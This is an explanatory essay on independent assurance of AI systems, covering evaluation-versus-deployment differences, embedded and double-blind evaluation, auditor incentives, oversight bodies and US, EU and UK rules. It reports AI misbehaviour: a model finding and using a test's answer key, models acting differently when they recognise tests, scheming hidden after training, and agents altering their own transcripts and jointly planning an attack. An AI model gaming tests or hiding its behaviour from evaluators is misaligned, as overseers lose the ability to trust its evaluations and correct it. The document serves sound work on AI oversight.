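An assurer can have plenty of access and still collect misleading evidence if the model behaves differently during tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had inferred which web research test it was taking, found the answer key online and used it. In other work, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

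Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions against their users' wishes. The training reduced covert actions in tests, but it also made the models more likely to reason about being tested. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, covert actions increased.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in conditions like ordinary use:

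ED = P_T − P_D

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme less than 10% of the time in use. If other evidence indicates that the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is about −20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

An assurer has to measure a model's behaviour in tests and in use separately, then compare the two. Running the same test more often will not reveal a difference between them, and an average over both settings can hide it. If one model always behaves safely in tests and never in use, and another behaves safely half the time in both, each scores 50% on an equal mixture of the two settings.

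The practical part of the proposal is about narrowing claims to fit the evidence. How much of a claim survives depends on what it says, as in these examples for the hospital:

| Claim | What survives if tests and use differ |
|---|---|
| The system can misfile an urgent letter | All of it, since one example is enough |
| The system misfiles 0.6% of urgent letters | A statement about the test, or a range for the clinic |
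| The system misfiles fewer than 1% of urgent letters | Possibly nothing, because the clinic's rate could be above 1% |
| Any claim about the clinic, when nobody has measured the difference | An open question and a description of the evidence that would settle it |

A claimed upper limit can still hold if the test was harsher than real use. If the assurer deliberately chose difficult letters and the system misfiled 0.8% of them, the rate for ordinary letters is probably no higher. For the training by OpenAI and Apollo, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the developer say that covert actions became less frequent under the reported test conditions, but not that the test alone shows a lasting reduction in real use. They want reports to print the original claim next to the narrower one and give the reason for the change.

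Much of this work needs only black-box access. Suppose the hospital blacked out patients' names before giving letters to the assurer. The assurer could run the same 300 letters twice, once with names blacked out and once with invented names in the gaps. If the system misfiles none of the first set and nine of the second, the differential is −3 percentage points, and the hospital should not rely on the claim of fewer than one in a hundred. The assurer doesn't have to decide whether the model "knew" it was being tested, and could then change one feature at a time to find the cause of the difference.

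The weak point is the imitation of ordinary use. If the model also treats the letters with invented names as a test, the two rates will match and the assurer will wrongly conclude that there is no problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to guess which version is which, but they accept that a model may notice features that people miss. They also applied their method only to published accounts of earlier incidents, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a live audit. Logs from real use would be a better comparison than any imitation, but the assurer can get them only from the developer or the hospital.

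### Evaluators inside the company

One answer to the access problem is to place outside evaluators inside the company, where they can follow the work instead of receiving a package at the end. By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). That month, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's plans included a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation.

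Embedding makes most sense for evidence that disappears before release. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that a tendency to scheme may appear midway through training and then become invisible in the finished model, the version everyone tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the three levels of access Apollo wants. Evaluators would first test intermediate versions of the model, then examine the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, and finally review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

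Apollo has tried the first level on a training run for o3, an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier version. Testing only the late version could not have shown this change. Apollo adds that these assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

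The third level most clearly needs somebody on the premises. A developer who notices disturbing reasoning in a model may retrain it on nicer-looking examples, and each correction can seem reasonable. After enough of them, the developer may have taught the model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the final documents would have trouble reconstructing what happened, while one who attended the meetings might notice it in time.

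Embedded evaluators give up some independence in return for deeper access. They see colleagues' problems every day and may start to accept the company's explanations too easily. Their knowledge of trade secrets also gives the company a reason to control what they publish. In October, Reuters reported a dispute over how much of these reviews the public would see, and METR's assessment of Anthropic that month ran into the same difficulty. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

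Embedded evaluators and outside auditors could reasonably do different jobs. Embedded evaluators are well placed to find problems and tell outside auditors which questions to ask, and the auditors can then test the answers. But when a developer announces that it has embedded evaluators, the public learns only that they work inside the company. To judge the evaluators' opinion, a reader also needs to know what they asked for, what the company refused, and who decided what they could publish.

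### Testing with both sides blind

The other answer is to let an assurer run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Normally one side has to reveal them. If the assurer sends test questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them and may train the next model on them, which would ruin the test. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset.

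In August 2026 Google tried a way round this with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops methods for auditing frontier AI. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial used software from OpenMined, which builds tools for working with private data. OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased safety questions from MLCommons, an industry body that makes benchmarks, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions.

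The test runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts the contents so that even the computer's owner can't read them. According to MINT Research, both parties first approve the code that will run, and then the encrypted questions and the encrypted model enter the enclave. The hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running, so neither side can substitute other code. The model answers the questions, and only AVERI can decrypt the results and grade them.

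The code can also contain secrets, so the designers let each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts could use only a short list of approved operations, none of which could send data out. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing the hidden parts couldn't leak the questions.

The trial fell short of this design. Rewriting all of Google's code to fit the rules was too much work, so AVERI accepted some parts that it could neither inspect nor restrict. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services both signed and verified the statement about the code, so an assurer who distrusted Google would still have had to rely on it at two important points. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, and Google had described it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of its generation. A frontier model would need many chips working together, which the designers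 aim to support next. The trial's setup added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

Even a perfect enclave would solve only part of the access problem. It would keep the questions out of the developer's training data. It would also make it much harder to swap answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' second task, because the developer couldn't change the agreed code during the test. But AVERI still saw only the model's answers, and a model can detect that it is being tested whether or not its developer has read the questions. Someone would also have to confirm that the enclave held the same model, filters and settings that customers use.

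Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method could work, but nothing about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was safe. That is reasonable for a trial of the method, but a hospital choosing a product would need to see the result.

The hospital has its own reason to want this kind of test. Its real letters would make the most realistic test, but they contain names, diagnoses and family troubles that it can't simply send to a company that wants to sell it software. In an enclave, the assurer could run last month's letters through the system unredacted without the developer ever reading them.

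## Who chooses, pays and oversees the assurer

In an enclave, the developer couldn't read the hospital's letters or change the agreed code during the test. But it could still have chosen the assurer and agreed the fee, and it could hire another firm next year. Ghanem and Al-Bander say this is the usual arrangement for third-party audits of algorithms, which are mostly done by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The hospital relies on the assurer's opinion but has no say in choosing the assurer.

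An assurer has a conflict of interest when one conclusion would benefit them more than another. The conflict exists even if the opinion turns out to be right, so pointing it out is not an accusation.

### How a competent assurer's judgement bends

Suppose the referral system's developer provides a third of a small assurance firm's income. The firm tests 500 urgent letters, and the system appears to misfile seven, or 1.4%, which is over the agreed limit of 1%. The developer's engineers reply that three of the seven weren't urgent. The assurer rereads those three, finds the objection reasonable and drops them from the test. That leaves four errors in 497 letters, or 0.8%, and the system passes.

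Each of the three decisions is defensible, because consultants disagree about letters like these. But nobody reread the letters that the consultants had marked routine, and some of those may have been urgent and also missed by the system. Rereading only the failures can lower the error rate but never raise it. METR noticed the same kind of one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's staff survey.

The pressure on the assurer starts before the testing and continues after it. The developer can choose a firm with a reputation for being accommodating, and the firm knows that this reputation brings in work. When they agree the scope, it is easier for the firm to give way on letters about children than to lose the contract. During the work, the assurer checks bad results much harder than good ones, because only bad results lead to a week of meetings. The developer then comments on the draft and asks for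 softer wording. A year later, the assurer cannot count those three letters as errors without admitting that last year's opinion was wrong.

An assurer in this position can still sincerely believe the opinion they give. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of people read the same file about a road accident and predicted how much a judge would award. Despite a bonus for accuracy, those playing the injured party predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the file. Assurers resemble the people who knew their role from the start, because they always know who is paying before they examine the evidence.

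A dishonest assurer believes the rate is 1.4% but reports 0.8%. Fines and whistleblowers can deter this, but they do much less about an assurer who sincerely believes that 0.8% is correct, and an interview about integrity would not reveal the bias. Sincere bias needs a different remedy, such as asking consultants to reread a mixture of letters without telling them which answers would help the developer, or changing who hires the assurer.

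The developer can get a biased result even from honest assurers, by sounding out several and hiring one that would pass its system. Suppose the system is borderline, so that any honest assurer has a 40% chance of passing it. If the developer quietly sounds out three firms, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, assuming they judge independently. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and audit firms.

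### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

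Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff repeated the pollution measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So for every 100 plants, at least 52 of the 93 clean reports were wrong.

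Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules but still understated pollution for the clients who paid them directly. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ, so this is a modest fall for an average plant, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. This may be because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

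The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat checks or the higher fee. Readings that bunch just below a limit also look more like made-up numbers than the slight distortion in the hospital example. The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives change what the auditor reports, but only indirect evidence about assurers who believe what they write.

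### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on the subject of the audit. A regulator or an association of hospitals could keep a list of competent assurers, pick one at random for each referral system and pay it a flat fee from a fund to which all the developers contribute. The developer could then no longer drop an assurer for giving a bad report.

Repeat checks could work even better for the hospital than they did in Gujarat, where the chimney smoke being measured changed from one day to the next. A second team can run the same 500 letters through the same version of the software, ask other consultants to mark them, and find out what happened to the seven failures. The fund could then pay a bonus for accuracy, as in the second year of the Gujarat experiment.

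However, nobody can check a frontier developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by measuring the risk again. A second assurer can reread the file and repeat some of the tests, which might reveal careless work, but the result is another opinion. Without a true value to compare these opinions with, the fund can't pay assurers for accuracy. The nearest substitute would be to score them on predictions that can be checked within months, such as how a new model will perform on a particular test.

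Scale is another difference. With hundreds of plants and many auditors, a lottery is easy to run and a bad match does little harm. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can assess them. A developer could also reasonably object to showing its trade secrets to a firm it had never met. A draw from three qualified assurers would still help, because it would weaken the link between an assurer's conclusion this year and its income the next.

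The plants in Gujarat cleaned up partly because a regulator could act on the reports. An honest opinion about an AI system may change nothing if no buyer, insurer or official responds to it.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues say that people should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Each option removes one source of pressure and leaves or creates another:

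| Who pays | Who chooses | What could still distort the work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The assurer wants to keep the client |
| All developers, through a fund | A regulator or a lottery | The assurer wants to stay on the list |
| The hospitals that use the system | The hospitals together | Each hospital would prefer the others to pay |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
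| The government | A public body | Ministers may want a particular answer |

Having the relying party pay creates a free-rider problem, because an assurer's opinion is easy to copy. Once one hospital has paid for a thorough report, the others can read it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to buy it. A national health service could solve this by buying one report for all hospitals to share.

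An insurer loses money if it passes a dangerous system, which gives it a good incentive to be accurate. But if a delayed diagnosis harms a patient and the family never claims, the insurer loses nothing. An insurer also can't pay out more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets beyond that point.

A fund with random assignment seems the best choice for products like the referral system, where there are many similar audits and someone can check the results. For frontier models, public appointment is probably better, because they could harm people who aren't customers. Public appointment would need safeguards against political pressure, and public bodies often struggle to match developers' salaries.

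### An auditor of auditors

In financial auditing, clients still pay their auditors, but in the US the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors' work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their files, and can fine firms or bar them from the work. The same law made a committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, responsible for choosing the auditor.

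Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, which would make it legitimate, while its independence would let it adapt as fast as a private company. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An inspector who opened the hospital assurer's file would see that the error count had fallen from seven to four, and could ask why the assurer had reread only the failures. Many assurers would be more careful if they knew this might happen.

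Many of the proposal's listed contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. These organisations would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they would also face inspection.

Inspection doesn't guarantee good audits. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, two decades after the board began. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The same figures can also be used to argue for inspection, since without it nobody would have known about the deficiencies.

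Cost is the most common objection. Somebody has to pay for both the audit and the inspection, which a large developer can afford more easily than a start-up. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that assurance will leave gaps across the market if it is too expensive for smaller developers. The obvious answer is to match the amount of work to the risk, but somebody then has to judge the risk before the audit.

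Capture, in which the inspected firms gain influence over the inspector, has happened on a small scale in accounting. The audit firm KPMG hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Capture could be worse in AI, where a few developers employ most of the experts and would naturally help to write the standards.

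Scarce talent is the hardest problem, because the solutions to the other problems make it worse. A new oversight body would compete with assurance firms for the same people. A cooling-off period would exclude researchers who have just left a developer, and they know best where faults might be hidden. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills work together on an audit, which spreads expertise but doesn't create more of it. An oversight body could reasonably start small by reopening a few files each year and publishing what it finds.

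### Grading independence

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question. In a 2026 protocol, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects. They designed the protocol for agentic systems and for AI agents that do the auditing.

The first grade concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and a separate organisation that the developer pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access.

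The second grade covers shared technology, such as the same model family or set of safety filters. The lowest grade is for an auditing tool built on the same model as the system it checks. A person who redoes an important check counts as a 3 for that check.

The third grade depends on whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs get 1 if the agent can't alter them but its provider can. Records get 2 if an outside witness would notice any later change, and 3 if secure hardware also prevents anyone from faking them when they are created.

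The audit is graded on control, technology and evidence, and its overall grade is the lowest of the three. The hospital's sorting system illustrates this rule, though it is far simpler than an agent. The audit gets 2 for control if the developer pays the assurer, 3 for technology if consultants reread the letters, and 1 for evidence if the assurer relies on the developer's own logs. Its overall grade is then 1. Paying the assurer from a central fund could raise the control grade to 3, but the overall grade would still be 1, so the hospital would do better to have someone else keep the logs.

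Even perfect grades don't show that the evidence covers enough. If the scanner drops second pages, the record of every scan can be secure and authentic but still lack those pages. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from and what it left out.

They also modelled a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, which used a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs. It reported 5.9% of the faults it could have seen, and none in half of the fault classes. The 5.9% figure depends on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses come from causes it shares with the first, and that the internal team reports only 60% of the problems it finds. Nobody has measured this rate in a real audit, so the figure is useful only as a warning about what happens when several weaknesses combine.

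The weakest-link rule can be too harsh. METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably get 0 or 1, because its analysis tools ran on one of the models under investigation and some agents had altered their own transcripts. Yet its finding that agents planned the attack together is convincing, since OpenAI had no reason to invent evidence against itself. A low grade should worry readers much more when the developer wanted the conclusion.

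### Who does the audits now

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews writing about audits of how an AI system fits together with other software, people and organisations. At the hospital, such an audit would include the scanner and the clinicians as well as the model. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents, mostly from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58.

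The researchers used aviation audits as their standard of comparison because auditors in aviation are external and independent, follow a recognised standard, and test whole systems when looking for faults in whole systems. The 58 documents met the last condition because the researchers had selected them for it. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

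Davis and colleagues report that more than half of the documents they reviewed named no explicit auditor. Developers took part in 47% of the audits, domain experts in 45% and end-users in 40%. About two-thirds of the documents described several roles sharing the work, which brings in more knowledge but can leave nobody responsible for the conclusion. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to insiders already having access to the data and models. That figure is probably rough, because many documents didn't say who the auditor was.

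About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying one, and the searches favoured academic work. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers imagine these audits than of what assurance firms did in 2026. It is still worrying that so many people designed an audit without deciding who should be independent of whom.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

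1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

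The structure is sensible because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to silence than one who reports to the managers whose work is being audited. But the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

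The accord leaves open who may act as the auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could hire a firm that had helped design the controls. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work in a business that would benefit from such rules, but the accord does have the gap they describe.

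In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

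A company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will use to assess its controls. An auditor who then helps write those standards will end up judging their own work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn much of this into law. The bill's July 2026 text lists Representative Jay Obernolte as its sponsor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

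It provides for two kinds of outside examination. A "large" frontier developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right to see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would have to list any conflicts of interest in a signed report.

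A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the developer had followed them. Under the bill's definition, the verifier has to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which can't be decided with a checklist.

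Verifiers would report at least every six months. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording before an official saw it. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent the verifiers were from the AI industry.

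But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the arrangement would get 2 out of 3 for control on the scale above. The main safeguard is that the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers might protect their licences by recommending every fix they could think of, which would make the important ones harder to pick out.

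The bill would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Without some protection, few firms would take on work where a single mistake could bankrupt them. But injured people could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so even careless verifiers would be protected. The threat of losing their licence would have to replace liability almost entirely as a deterrent to carelessness.

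### Duties in California, New York and the EU

The laws passed so far require less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an audit. New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. New York City's hiring law is much narrower but does require an independent auditor.

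In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. (It has separate rules on outside assessment for high-risk products.) Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to let independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

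The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and require the developer to give them access. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to the top grade for control, because the developer neither picks nor pays the experts. However, it is a discretionary power, not a routine audit.

Where no law requires a review, a developer can refuse one. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let a leading British AI safety institute test its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That same week, Anthropic offered "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI. A company can have good reasons for refusing a particular reviewer, and that organisation may well have been the better choice. But Anthropic made the choice itself, and the public can't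 compare the organisation's review with the one the institute would have done.

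## How assurers are trained, certified and disciplined

Even a regulator choosing Anthropic's reviewer would need a way to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. The hospital has the same problem, because anyone in Britain may call themselves an AI assurer. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), over 524 companies operate in the country's AI assurance market, and the quality of what they sell is unclear.

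### What a profession adds to individual skill

Suppose a hospital manager reads that the assurer dropped three letters from the test because, on a second reading, they weren't urgent. The manager can't judge whether that decision was right, or whether a second assurer's opinion of it is right. But if the assurer belongs to a profession that works properly, the manager can find out a lot about the person who made the decision.

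Professions usually begin with an entry requirement, such as an exam. The examiners know the answers to their own questions, so unlike the manager, they can tell whether a confident answer is correct. But an exam mostly tests knowledge. A candidate might define sampling bias perfectly and still not notice it when a developer asks them to recheck only the failures.

Supervised practice fills some of that gap. A trainee works on real engagements under an experienced assurer, and ideally writes down a verdict before hearing the supervisor's. This gives the manager reason to think that someone competent has watched the trainee make decisions. But trainees also pick up their supervisors' blind spots, and a supervisor who rarely learns how past opinions turned out can't correct them.

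A code of ethics helps an assurer refuse a developer who asks for softer wording. The assurer can reply that anyone else bound by the code would also have to refuse, so the developer has less reason to look for another assurer. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, the British professional body for IT, told a conference that professionals sometimes have to challenge something "even if doing so is awkward" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

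A public register lets a manager check in a minute whether an assurer is still a member of the profession and in which specialism. Without one, an expelled assurer could keep using the title, and few clients would find out.

In peer review, other members open some of the assurer's files. If an assurer signs 50 opinions a year and distorts the judgement in five of them, reviewers who pick five files at random have about a 42% chance of opening at least one of the bad ones. If they recognise a bad file only half the time, the chance of catching the assurer falls to 23%, though it rises to about 54% over three years of such reviews. Peer review can therefore expose an assurer who distorts judgements regularly, but it will usually miss one who does so once.

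A complaints process lets someone who learns of a failure, such as a family doctor whose patient waited too long, report it. If the profession can remove members, an assurer risks their career with each opinion, not just one client. The threat of removal mainly deters assurers who would knowingly distort a result, so peer reviewers have to catch honest mistakes.

These measures do little on their own. Members can ignore a code that nobody enforces, and membership of a professional body that never removes anyone does not show that a person meets its standards.

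### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit, founded by large technology companies, that brings together businesses, researchers and civil society groups. Its argument in Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published in March 2026, is that organisations increasingly rely on outside experts to evaluate AI, but even a rigorous evaluation may achieve little if people lack confidence in the evaluator's impartiality, competence and professionalism. It therefore wants several groups to give people grounds for that confidence:

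| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Policymakers | Give priority to a skills framework and professional standards; foster professional organisations and monitor them |
| Overseeing bodies | Assess competence regularly; require continuing training; keep public registers; run peer review and complaints; publish disciplinary outcomes |
| Funders | Pay for independent assurance capacity, especially in non-profit and public-interest work |
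| Assurers and their associations | Publish ethical standards and membership criteria; vet applicants; investigate violations and expel members when appropriate |

The Partnership on AI asks associations to consider standard terms that would let overseers see client information. The hospital's assurer probably signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. If the family doctor complains, investigators without such a term may have to rule on the three dropped letters without reading them. Asking associations only to consider these terms is too weak, because the whole complaints process depends on them.

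It also calls for overseeing bodies to require professional indemnity cover, if the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. This could help outsiders by providing money to pay successful claims. It could also add another check on an assurer's work, if the insurer looks into the assurer's record before setting the premium.

The plan's weak point is that associations may be reluctant to expel members because they depend on subscriptions for income. Separate oversight bodies and published disciplinary outcomes would help, as would the auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI.

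### Three routes in the UK roadmap

In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compared three ways of raising the quality of outside assurers. They differ in whether somebody checks the person, the method or the firm:

| Route | What somebody checks | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person's skills and conduct | Clients can see that staff have suitable skills | It needs courses and qualifications to support it |
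| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different assurers work more consistently | It is slow and costly, and methods keep changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | The firm gets a recognised mark and a directory entry | Few suitable standards exist yet |

Professionalisation can take two forms. With certification, a person learns a subject through a course. With registration, an authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard.

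The UK government chose to begin with the profession because it thought the market was not mature enough for certifying assurance methods or accrediting assurance firms. Certifying a method could imply that experts agree on it when they don't, and it could be expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. General requirements for accreditation would be hard to write because assurance firms do such varied work.

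DSIT planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, rather than a regulated professional body. It would consider certification or registration later, perhaps for auditors first because auditing is relatively mature. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has one general standard of competence and recognises specialisms within it.

This order is sensible, but immature methods also make it hard to examine assurers, because examiners need something to mark the answers against. Certifying individuals also fits badly with how assurers work. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that assurance takes technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and an understanding of risk management. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have deep expertise in all three,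 and preferred teams of specialists. Even if every certificate were accurate, the developer's assurer could still send the hospital the wrong team, such as three certified statisticians and nobody who has worked in a clinic.

Another possibility is to extend an existing profession such as accountancy, which already has exams, a professional code and a disciplinary system. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025) that assurers can apply ISAE 3000 to AI, although people still debate whether it is sufficient. Extending accountancy would be quicker than building a new profession, but most people who can test a model aren't accountants.

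### The consortium's first months

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS leads the consortium, and the other members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

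Its first-year tasks, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), are the code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information assurers need from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds recommendations on data standards and the profession's future, and describes a register as a likely way for assurers to show they follow the code.

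In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The consortium launched that same week, and Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear where in government the consortium would sit. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who had announced the consortium, stayed in charge of AI and gained the right to attend cabinet. But the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake because three departments with wider briefs would find it harder to coordinate.

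In September, techUK's *One year on* reported that the code, the framework and the information map were all under way. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that the National Physical Laboratory had opened a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the science of testing, and was asking for evidence until 9 October on which problems to tackle first. At the end of November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". In December 2026, a hospital choosing an assurer still can't look one up on a register from the consortium.

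Several members also have something to gain. BCS offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI and has called for AI practitioners to be professionally registered, BSI sells a service that audits algorithms, and UKAS accredits certifiers. Their experience is a good reason to include them, but such a group is unlikely to conclude that the field needs fewer credentials. The government wants the market to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, and strict entry requirements could slow that growth.

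### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

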